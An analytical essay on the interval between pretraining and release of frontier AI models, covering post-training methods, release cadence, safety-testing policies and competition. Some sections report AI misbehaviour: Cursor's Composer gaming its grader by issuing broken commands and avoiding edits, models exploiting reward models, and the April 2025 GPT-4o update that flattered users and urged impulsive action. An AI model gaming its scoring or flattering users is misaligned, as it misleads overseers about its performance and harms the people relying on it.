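Anthropic publishes more dates than most labs, but not when pretraining ends. Its training data cutoffs put an upper limit on the time between a model's final checkpoint and its release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has training data up to July 2025 and came out on 29 September, so its final checkpoint was at most 90 days old at release, counting from 1 July. The same calculation gives a limit of 115 days for Opus 4.5, which has data up to August and came out on 24 November.

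For Opus 4.6, the limit is too loose to be useful. The model also has data up to August 2025 but launched on 5 February 2026, so its final checkpoint was at most 188 days old and could have been only a week old. If a lab keeps training a model without adding newer data, the limit rises regardless of how the actual wait changes.

The interval for Claude Mythos Preview has a different starting point, 24 February 2026, when staff began using the model widely. Selected partners got access between 36 and 65 days later, but the model had not yet been released to the public.

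Claude 3.5 Opus was never released, so it has no interval, and any table of released models will leave it out. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Anthropic trained the model and found that it did better than its predecessor on tests, but not by as much as its size and cost should have allowed. By October 2024, observers had noticed that some of Anthropic's web pages no longer said the model was coming. The company called this a marketing decision, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that he still planned to release the model but would not give a date.

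Even less evidence is available for Google. Bloomberg reported in the same story that a forthcoming version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, but gave no date for its training. Google's spokesperson replied that the company was pleased with Gemini's progress. None of the five Gemini models in the list of major releases has a publicly known date for the end of pretraining.

### The intervals side by side

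| Model | What marks the start | Starting date | Release | Days | Source for the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | end of the "initial round" of training | September 2024 | 27 February 2025 | 150 to 179 | press reports from unnamed people (NDTV, Tom's Hardware) |
| Grok 3 | end of pretraining | 1 to 10 January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | 38 to 47 | developer's own statements (Tom's Hardware, Junge), with the days inferred |
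| GPT-5.5 | latest possible end of pretraining | 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | at least 30 | press report of a leaked memo (The Decoder) |
| o3 | preview of a different version | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 (not a pre-release interval) | developer's announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | wide internal use begins | 24 February 2026 | April 2026, selected partners only | 36 to 65 (not a public release) | developer's system card |

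Only the figures for GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and GPT-5.5 are comparable, because all three measure the time from the end of pretraining to a public release. Even GPT-5.5 came out in stages, as paying users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, got it on 23 April, but developers who wanted to build on it had to wait until OpenAI added cybersecurity guardrails. Later in 2026, the end of the interval also became harder to date. GPT-5.6, for instance, first went to a small group of partners in a preview that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) dates to 26 June.

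### Did the wait get shorter?

The interval probably shrank at OpenAI. GPT-3.5 took perhaps eight to eleven months to go from the end of training to the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 took about seven from the end of pretraining, GPT-4.5 took five or six, and GPT-5.5 probably took one to three. Each was a new base model, not an update, so the intervals are roughly comparable. The drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is small, though, and could come entirely from where the dates fall within their months and a few weeks of chance variation. Most of the decline depends on GPT-5.5, whose interval has the least certain starting date.

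There is too little data across the industry to show a trend. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 came out ten days apart, but the interval between training and release was at least three times as long for GPT-4.5. A change over time can't explain that difference. OpenAI was disappointed with its model, while xAI was happy to launch Grok 3 and keep improving it in public. If companies and models can differ this much within one month, a fall from 150 days in early 2025 to perhaps 60 in early 2026 might also reflect a difference in quality between two models.

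Of the three comparable waits in the table, Grok 3's is the only one that outsiders can confidently put at less than two months from the end of pretraining. Other reported waits of only weeks may be measured from the final checkpoint, and GPT-4's wait may have been just as short by that measure.

Much of what closed labs released in these years was updates to an existing base model. A short wait between the final checkpoint and release is most plausible for these updates, since the lab has already done the slowest part of the work, but none of the updates in the list of releases has a public date for its final checkpoint. Measured from pretraining, the interval would grow with each update because the base gets older. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5's base for two more months and released the result in June 2026, the interval would have been at least two months longer than GPT-5.5's, even if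 customers received the new checkpoint a day after OpenAI saved it.

Outsiders often cannot tell which releases are updates. Brockman credited much of the leap in OpenAI's models in December 2025 to "better base models", but he did not say which models had new bases or when OpenAI had finished pretraining them. OpenAI's staff may not always think of training as having an end date. Peter Hoeschele, who runs the company's Stargate data centre team, said in October 2025 that its models are essentially in constant training, according to The Information.

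### Which models get a date?

The three dated models are not a random sample. Outsiders learned when each model finished pretraining because someone had a reason to talk about it, and that reason is often related to the length of the interval before release.

Executives tend to announce the end of pretraining when a launch is close. Musk began his post on Grok 3 with "Grok 3 is coming soon". Altman promised a strong model within weeks in a memo that also helped explain to staff why OpenAI was shutting down Sora. Neither had much reason to mention a base model that was doing badly after pretraining.

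Suppose a lab pretrains ten models and releases five of them five weeks after pretraining ends and the other five after five months. If the chief executive announces the end of pretraining only when a launch is near, outsiders will have dates for the five quick models and will conclude that the lab takes five weeks. The true average is about three months, so their estimate will be too low by a factor of more than two, even if every announcement is accurate.

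Leaks about troubled models, by contrast, add long waits to the record. Orion's long wait is known because reporters wrote about its training, partly because employees were disappointed with it. Leaks help less when a lab abandons a model. Claude 3.5 Opus would have had one of the longest waits of the period if Anthropic had released it in mid-2025. Anthropic never did, so the model isn't counted, and the average wait looks shorter than it would if abandoned models were included.

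A lab can also announce the end of pretraining as much as six weeks late, but it cannot truthfully announce it early. When outsiders count from the announcement, as they did with GPT-5.5, any error therefore makes the wait look shorter than it was. This matters little for Grok 3, because the launch notes give a separate date that agrees with Musk's post. For GPT-5.5, the error could be more than half of the actual wait.

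Published figures probably understate the time between training and release for new base models, although nobody can say by how much without dates for the models that lack them. Labs could easily fix this by printing two dates in each system card, one for the end of pretraining and one for the final checkpoint. OpenAI came close to doing so for GPT-4 in 2023, when it published the month training ended. It did not do the same for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.5, so the dates for both come from journalists and their sources.

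## Did post-training get faster?

Parts of post-training became much faster after GPT-4. The biggest time saving was in grading models' answers. This used to depend on paid raters, but programs and other models can now grade answers by the million. Labs also began to do far more post-training, which offset at least some of the time saved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not seem to have published how long this stage took for any of their models, so the most reliable figures come from developers that release their models' weights.

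### How OpenAI post-trained GPT-4

OpenAI's basic method for GPT-4 had four steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the base model to imitate them.
2. Contractors then read several answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst.
3. OpenAI trained the reward model on those rankings.
4. OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on GPT-4, using the reward model's scores.

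The first two steps depend on human work, and the last two, which run on chips, can't start until enough examples and rankings have come in. The results of those last two steps often create more work for the raters. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the model still misbehaved after this training on prompts where its instructions to the raters had been too vague. To fix such a fault with human ratings alone, a lab has to rewrite the instructions, collect new rankings, retrain the reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning. If the raters need two weeks for each round, six rounds take three months, even if the computing for each round is done overnight.

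People also did work outside the four steps. Reviewers helped sort users' prompts into categories, and OpenAI paid raters to try to get around the model's refusals so that it could train on the results. The outside experts' rounds of attacks on the model took more time. OpenAI did not publish how long any of this took.

### Replacing the raters

OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to do some of the raters' work. The copy of GPT-4 that graded answers had no special training for it, so staff could change a rule by editing the rubric. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to correct facts the model had invented. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the false statements in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked it again, up to five times. OpenAI added the pairs of original and corrected answers to the reward model's training data.

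AI-written feedback alone therefore can't explain why later models came out sooner, because OpenAI already had it during GPT-4's seven-month wait. Afterwards, it did more of the work. Dario Amodei said in late 2024 that Anthropic was using new ways to train its models against themselves "every day", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Anthropic also sometimes reused human preference data from older models, although the data worked somewhat better on the model it came from.

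The Chinese developer DeepSeek used AI for even more of the rating. It built a helpfulness reward model for its reasoning model R1 from 66,000 pairs of answers, and an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged every pair. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3 compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

A bigger change came with training on tasks that have checkable answers. A program can compare a mathematics answer with the known result, or run code against test cases. DeepSeek used this method, without human examples, to train R1-Zero, a first version of its R1 model. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and simple rules scored all 512. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to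 77.9%.

For these tasks, a lab can skip both the rankings and the reward model. DeepSeek preferred fixed rules because models learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes in long training runs, and retraining the reward model to correct them takes computing power and complicates the process.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mix of reasoning and general answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Other developers, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, followed much the same recipe, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

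Automatic graders help much less with tone, tact or deciding when to refuse, because a program has no correct answer to check against. DeepSeek still needed 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training round, because the model began to exploit them when it trained on them for longer.

### What open developers measured

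DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and then R1 for about 80 hours on the same number, for a total of less than twelve days.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives start-to-finish timings for training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit that publishes its models' weights, data and training logs. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Within post-training, supervised fine-tuning took two days and the first reinforcement-learning run took five. Between those two stages, the team trained the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, a method that needs no separate reward model.

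| Model | What the time covers | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | reinforcement learning | 512 | 198 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | training after R1-Zero | 512 | about 80 hours |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | all post-training | up to 1,024 | about 9 days |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | further reinforcement learning | 224 | 21 days |

Running evaluations, combining checkpoints and dealing with unstable machines seem to have taken nearly three of Olmo's nine days. AI agents that watch training runs and restart them after a crash could save some of that time. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had helped it build filters for new kinds of harmful content faster. But neither company's account shows how many days such help saves across post-training, and the durations in the table don't measure it.

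These figures are a poor guide to how long a closed lab needs. They cover only the final runs of a method the developers had already worked out. DeepSeek first experimented on a smaller model, and the Olmo team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. Neither figure includes that research, any outside safety testing, or the work of preparing a product for millions of customers.

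At closed labs, the uncounted work outside final training runs may be very large. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of models it released. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Spending is only a rough guide to time, but these estimates suggest that a lab's final runs could get much shorter without its whole development process speeding up by nearly as much.

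R1 is also an imperfect stand-in because its reinforcement learning was small. DeepSeek put the cost of that stage, including its data, at $294,000. That is about 5% of the cost of training V3, the underlying model, which was $5.576 million by a similar calculation. Closed labs have since made the reinforcement learning stage much larger.

### The steps that grew

In February 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for its coding model Composer 1.5, starting from the same pretrained model as the previous version. Post-training used more computing power than pretraining the base model did, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). Cursor didn't say how long the run took, and a specialised coding model may need an unusual amount of this kind of training.

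Still, other observers describe a similar shift at the largest labs. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, argue that major gains in ability now come from scaling up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI also chose to scale post-training for GPT-5, which used less computing power for training than GPT-4.5, because this helped more than a bigger base model would have. It also thinks that scaling post-training on a base as heavily pretrained as GPT-4.5's would have left OpenAI short of time and of computing power for experiments. If that is right, the length of post-training limited what OpenAI could build in 2025, even though its graders were much faster than in 2022.

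Reinforcement learning also takes a long time for the computing power it uses. The model has to write long answers before they can be scored, and Denain and Wu assume that chips do much less useful work per hour at this stage than in pretraining. The Olmo team made its reinforcement learning four times as fast, but then continued its best run for another 21 days. That extra training used about a tenth as much chip time as pretraining but lasted nearly half as many days.

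The returns from reinforcement learning may also be getting worse. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated from OpenAI's benchmark results that a lab needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing power when it answers. He thinks labs could make such increases only because they started from a very low base. Epoch AI, in a partly sceptical reply, notes that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. If Ord is right, labs that want further large gains from reinforcement learning will need longer runs or many more chips.

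Automatic grading also creates work that GPT-4's raters never had to do. Staff have to write the tasks and graders, then find out how the model is cheating. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes a version of Composer that learned to issue broken commands when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor discarded examples with broken commands, so the model was never penalised for them. Another version avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem only by monitoring how often the model edited code. Staff had to diagnose each fault and change the scoring before they could trust further training.

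### Where lab leaders say the time goes

The fullest account from a lab leader is Amodei's, given on the Lex Fridman Podcast when Fridman asked him what took so long between Claude 3 Opus and its planned successor, 3.5 Opus. Amodei said pretraining often takes months. Post-training comes next, and he said it was "getting larger and larger" and often took effort to get right because it was less of an exact science. In his account, early partners then try the model, and Anthropic and outside groups, including the American and British government institutes, test it for catastrophic risks. Finally, engineers have to get the model running efficiently and make it available to customers.

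Amodei gave a length of time only for pretraining, so his answer doesn't settle how the rest of the wait was divided. It does count against the idea that post-training had become a quick final step by late 2024. He would have had less reason to exaggerate the difficulty of post-training than that of safety testing, which a lab leader might well emphasise when explaining a delay. He said Anthropic was trying to streamline every stage, and that much of the difficulty was software engineering.

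Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, as saying that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it bets on a large pretraining run. Experiments to test those algorithms can take a long time, but they happen before pretraining ends, so the time between training and release does not include them.

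### Work that moved out of the interval

Douglas's point suggests that the waits may have shortened because labs now do more post-training before pretraining ends, even if post-training takes as long as ever. Suppose a model needs 26 weeks of pretraining and 30 weeks of other work. Of those 30 weeks, 12 go to collecting example answers and ratings, eight to building graders and practice tasks, and six to trial runs on smaller models. The final post-training run then takes three weeks, and testing the result takes one.

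If a lab waits until pretraining ends to start the other work, it will release the model 30 weeks later. But the first 26 weeks of that work don't strictly need the finished base model, so the lab can do them before pretraining, or during it if it has enough staff and chips.

| When the lab does the 26 weeks of preparation | Weeks from end of pretraining to release | Weeks from start of project to release |
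|---|---|---|
| after pretraining | 30 | 56 |
| before pretraining | 4 | 56 |
| during pretraining | 4 | 30 |

Every row has the same tasks, and each task takes the same time. If the lab prepares before pretraining, the interval from the end of pretraining to release falls from 30 weeks to four, but customers get the model no sooner. If it prepares during pretraining, the interval is also four weeks, and customers get the model 26 weeks sooner because the work overlaps. An outsider who knows only when pretraining ended and when the model came out can't tell these two cases apart, and could easily mistake either for faster post-training. The final-checkpoint interval is one week in all three rows.

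Developers do shift work earlier in this way. DeepSeek and the Olmo team tested their methods on smaller models first. The Olmo team also included instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. Amodei's remark about reusing preference data shows that a lab can collect some ratings before the new model exists.

This preparation has limits, because older preference data is less effective on a new model. The Olmo team also had to run several experiments on each base model to find the right settings for reinforcement learning, because nobody has a good enough theory to predict them. A disappointing base model, as GPT-4.5's reportedly was, can make much of the preparation useless. The four weeks in the example are therefore closer to a best case than a typical one.

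Labs can also keep training until just before launch, which shortens the wait only if outsiders count it from the final checkpoint. Cursor took this furthest with Composer, which, like Grok 3, hardly had a final checkpoint. In March 2026, Cursor was collecting users' reactions to the current version, adjusting the model, running automatic tests and releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

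In Olmo's case, the length of post-training depended heavily on when the developer chose to stop. The institute released Olmo 3 after about nine days of post-training and carried on with the 21-day run that produced Olmo 3.1. If it had waited for that run to finish before releasing, post-training would have lasted about 30 days, with the team working at the same speed.

GPT-4.5 is a partial test of whether better methods were enough to shorten the time between training and release. It reportedly finished its initial training in September 2024, the same month OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI therefore already knew how to use large-scale reinforcement learning with automatic graders, but GPT-4.5 still spent months in post-training. The test is only partial because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and its main problem seems to have been that it was disappointing.

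GPT-5.5 was probably released one to three months after pretraining ended, even though labs were doing much more reinforcement learning than in 2024. OpenAI could have done this by using many more chips, by preparing the later stages while pretraining was still running, or both. Faster grading would have helped, but it probably would not have been enough on its own.

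## Did continuous release pipelines shorten the wait?

After GPT-4, the closed labs moved from rare flagship launches to frequent releases with small changes in the version number. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. By 23 April 2026 it had also released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, about one every nine weeks. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that the last two came six weeks apart and that models were increasingly changing through "continuous, incremental updates". Brockman conceded at the launch briefing that it was "probably getting hard to distinguish one from another".

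Version numbers make the speedup in releases look larger than it was. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its customers did not have to wait that long for a better model. Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much is new in each release. GPT-5.5 had a newly pretrained base, although its number suggests a minor update to GPT-5.4.

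### How much faster did releases become?

OpenAI and Anthropic made 18 of the 26 major releases between January 2024 and April 2026, with four in 2024, ten in 2025 and four in the first four months of 2026. The count is small and the definition of "major" is debatable, but larger counts show the same trend.

In *The Release Clock*, the newsletter writer Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven labs between GPT-4's launch and July 2026. By his count, OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29. His work warrants some caution. For example, he gives the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 29 months, when it was nearly three years.

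Segreto's industry-wide gap fell further, from 38 days in 2023 to eight in 2026, but he points out that much of the drop comes from new labs joining the count. If four labs each release a model every eight weeks, a new model appears every two weeks on average. If four more labs join at the same pace, the gap drops to one week, although no lab has sped up. Only the gaps between a single company's releases reflect how that company works.

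Release totals also depend heavily on what people count. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that an AI tool generated from public trackers, lists 223 releases from ten labs since June 2018. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers almost the same period and lists 375 releases from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

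GovAI's dataset is the best candidate for a sound count of releases, and it averages about four a month over eight years. But GovAI built it to study regional delays, and its summary has no yearly totals, so this average cannot show whether the pace increased. The study also shows that one model can have several release dates. About 11% of releases reached the EU later than the US or not at all. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans to use Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app, though European developers got API access at the same time as Americans. Measuring the time from training to US launch can therefore understate the wait by more than two months for some customers.

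### Why a fast cadence doesn't prove a short wait

A lab that works on several models at once can release them often even if each one waits a long time. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the relationship:

average number of models in progress = releases per week × average weeks each model takes

If a lab releases a model every six weeks and each model takes 24 weeks to go from the end of pretraining to release, the lab has 24 / 6 = 4 models between those two points at any time. When the oldest is 20 weeks past pretraining, for example, the others would be 14, 8 and 2 weeks past it. Customers would see a new model every six weeks, even though each model had waited 24 weeks.

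| Lab | Models in progress | Weeks from end of pretraining to release | Weeks between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Lab A could quadruple its release cadence by adding staff and chips to develop four times as many models at once (Lab B), or by finishing each model in a quarter of the time (Lab C). Labs B and C look the same from the outside. Release dates give only the cadence, which is one of the three quantities in the formula, so working out the time per model also requires knowing how many models are in development at once.

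The law holds for long-run averages, so it is less accurate for a lab that is growing quickly. A calculation from release dates alone also undercounts the models in progress, because it misses abandoned models like Claude 3.5 Opus, which take up staff and chips for months but are never released.

The most direct way to tell Lab B from Lab C is to compare dates for consecutive models. Lab B finishes pretraining its next model long before it releases the current one, while Lab C finishes at about the time it releases the current one. Labs rarely publish these dates, so the remaining evidence is indirect.

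A lab with several models in progress can keep releasing others when one is delayed, whereas at a lab that works on one model at a time, a delay holds up every later model. OpenAI had several in progress in late 2024. While Orion, the future GPT-4.5, spent months in post-training, the company released the full version of o1 on 5 December and demonstrated o3 two weeks later. How often it released models in those months therefore doesn't show how long Orion waited, which was five or six months. Altman complained that autumn that OpenAI could not ship as many things in parallel as it wanted, which also suggests that the company was limited by its chips and not by the length of each project.

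GPT-5.5 is harder to classify. If GPT-5.4 came out six weeks earlier, around 12 March, OpenAI was almost certainly pretraining GPT-5.5's base while it finished GPT-5.4, because pretraining takes weeks or months and was over by 24 March. But GPT-5.5 probably waited only one to three months after pretraining. If that wait were typical and OpenAI released a model every six weeks, Little's law would put the average number of models waiting between about 0.7 and two. OpenAI would then be closer to Lab C than to Lab B in how long its models wait, and its quick cadence would reflect short waits as well as parallel projects. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one model with an uncertain starting date, and some of the releases around it may have been updates to older bases.

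Frequent releases shorten one kind of wait, the time between finishing an improvement and the next launch. If researchers finish an improvement on a random day, it waits an average of 26 weeks at a lab that releases one flagship a year, but three weeks at a lab that releases every six weeks. Segreto notes that labs can make this switch only once. Going from a release every six weeks to one every day would save less than three more weeks.

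### How little training an update needs

An update can skip pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates models in ChatGPT by putting an existing base model through new post-training. Staff usually test many small changes to this training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single new model. By early May 2025, a year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had released five major updates to it this way.

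In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which sets rules for testing models for severe risks, OpenAI gave another reason for its faster cadence. It wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it could release better models more often. This may be less true of later models, because labs have since made their reinforcement learning runs much larger.

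When a lab updates a model without pretraining a new base, the wait between the end of pretraining and release gets longer, because the base is older with each update. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, about eleven months after launching it. If the update used the original base, pretraining had ended at least eleven months before users got it. The wait between the final checkpoint and release was probably weeks, although OpenAI gave no date for the checkpoint.

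Continuous updating cannot by itself explain why Grok 3 and GPT-5.5 came out so soon after pretraining, because both had new base models and their developers could not skip the slowest stage. A lab with a regular release process could still have saved time on them, because the tests, filters and approval steps from the previous release were already in place.

### When old test results still count

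Developers also save time on an update by relying on tests of an earlier version, as OpenAI did with o1. According to the *Scope of testing* section of the model's system card, the company tested a near-final checkpoint and then improved how well the model followed instructions and formatted its answers. OpenAI decided that its earlier results for frontier risks still applied because the base model was the same and the later changes were small.

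The *Preparedness Framework* makes this kind of decision routine. Before OpenAI releases any frontier model, it must test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The same rules apply to an incremental update only if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. The framework has a "High" threshold for abilities that significantly raise an existing risk, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. If a model is below that threshold, its fine-tuned or compressed versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

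The difficulty with this rule is that staff may not notice an unexpected increase in capability without running the tests. OpenAI partly addresses this with automated tests it can run often, and human experts do occasional "deep dives" to check the results. The company also reuses safeguards, and expected most releases to need few new ones and little extra stress-testing. That could save weeks on a new base model as well as on an update.

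Anthropic changed its testing rules as its releases became more frequent. Its first policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months. Effective compute measures an improvement from any source by the extra pretraining that would have produced it. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that its latest round of tests had finished three days late, and that a longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work. In a forum discussion, *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, a critic quoted both rules and called the new one weaker.

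Both readings are reasonable, because less frequent tests can be more thorough, but more releases then pass between them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 to February 2026 began with a preliminary assessment. It required a full one only if the new model had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, or if the officer in charge of the policy asked for it. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary". At one release every 29 days, Segreto's figure for 2026, Anthropic could release six models in six months after one full assessment, though it was free to test more.

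The rule compares each model with the last fully assessed one, so small updates add up. Suppose each of five successive updates has 1.4 times the effective compute of the model before it. Relative to the last fully assessed model, they have 1.4, 2.0, 2.7, 3.8 and 5.4 times the effective compute, so the fifth exceeds the fourfold limit and requires a new assessment. If each were compared only with its immediate predecessor, none would come close to the limit. OpenAI's framework has no such fixed starting point for judging whether an increase is significant.

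Anthropic has since separated its risk analysis further from individual releases. Under a 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and usually analyses similar models together. It still publishes a system card with each new model, and a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

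European rules also allow results to carry over. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Developers can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training. They don't have to give outside evaluators free access to a model after release if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a similar exemption from independent evaluation, which depends partly on how the two models compare on benchmarks.

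OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the European code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception matters more as releases speed up. A lab that releases a more capable model every six weeks would qualify on roughly 30 days out of every 42, and a lab that releases one every four weeks would always qualify. The exception is sensible if the next model gets a full assessment of its own, but much less so if that assessment relies on the report OpenAI chose not to update.

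### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's account of what went wrong is unusually detailed for a closed lab. It lists the steps between finishing an update and releasing it, all of which the company had completed for this one.

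| Step | How OpenAI normally uses it | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | runs the model on test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | results were generally good, but no test measured sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | experienced staff use the model and judge how it behaves | some said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | look mainly for direct harm by a malicious user | flattery of ordinary users fell outside their main focus |
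| Small A/B test | a few users get the new version, and staff compare their reactions with other users' | the users seemed to like it |

OpenAI runs its severe-risk tests and red teaming only on potential frontier models and risky new products. The severe-risk tests would probably not have helped here, because the *Preparedness Framework* does not cover flattery. Staff chose to trust the good numbers over the unease of a few expert testers.

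The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores for reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Test results for one version may therefore not carry over to the next, even when each change between them has tested well alone.

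OpenAI did not say that it had hurried, and gave no dates for the review. Running the same tests for more days would probably have produced the same good results, because none of them checked for this fault. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out why some of its testers were uneasy.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Frequent updates made this quick repair possible because OpenAI had a recent version ready to replace the faulty one. But they also meant that ChatGPT's users found a problem that OpenAI's testers had only partly noticed.

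OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. Afterwards it wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to add an early trial with volunteers. These checks will lengthen the wait between an update's final checkpoint and its release unless OpenAI can run them alongside the existing ones.

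## Did competition shorten the wait?

Once several labs were releasing models every few weeks, a lab that held back a finished model risked launching it after rivals had released better ones. This gave every lab a reason to release sooner, but it is much harder to establish whether labs did so for that reason, and how many days it saved them.

### What a lab loses by waiting

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the top spot and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

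GPT-4 waited at least 195 days, or about 28 weeks, between the end of pretraining and its launch. Suppose a lab has a model that would take the lead if it launched today. Every week of waiting then takes a week off its time at the top:

weeks left at the top = length of the lead − weeks of waiting (never below zero)

| Length of the lead | Weeks left after a 4-week wait | Weeks left after a 28-week wait |
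|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks, like GPT-4's | 46 | 22 |
| 7 weeks, the median since | 3 | 0 |

A 28-week wait uses up a little over half of a year-long lead like GPT-4's. If leads last only seven weeks, rivals would release better models in weeks 7, 14, 21 and 28 of that wait, the last on the day the unreleased model came out. A four-week wait would use up 57% of a seven-week lead, about the same share as 28 weeks of GPT-4's.

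This calculation assumes that the model doesn't improve while the lab holds it, but OpenAI was still training GPT-4 for much of its wait, and the base model it had in August 2022 was too awkward to sell. It also treats GPT-4's 50 weeks as the lead it would have had without waiting, but Epoch counts those weeks from the public release. If OpenAI could have launched in August 2022, and Claude 3 Opus had still come out in February 2024, GPT-4 would have led for about 78 weeks. The wait would then have used up about a third of its possible lead, not half.

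It also assumes that rivals neither wait nor react. If every lab held its models for an extra two months, leads would last about as long as before. Releasing a model also gives rivals a target to match, so holding one back could slow them down. OpenAI considered this effect when it consulted forecasters before launching GPT-4.

Closed labs also compete with models that anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A leading closed model left unchanged for 28 weeks would probably be less capable than some of them at launch.

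### Rivals or the lab's own next model?

The seven-week median makes rivals look faster than they were, because Epoch AI counts a change at the top even when a lab overtakes itself. OpenAI's own models ended three of the six longest leads. o1 overtook o1-mini after 96 days, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro after 58, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 after 61. GPT-5 scored 150.00 and GPT-5 Pro scored 150.48, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI acknowledges that it counts any increase, and that some leads would be longer if it counted only clear increases.

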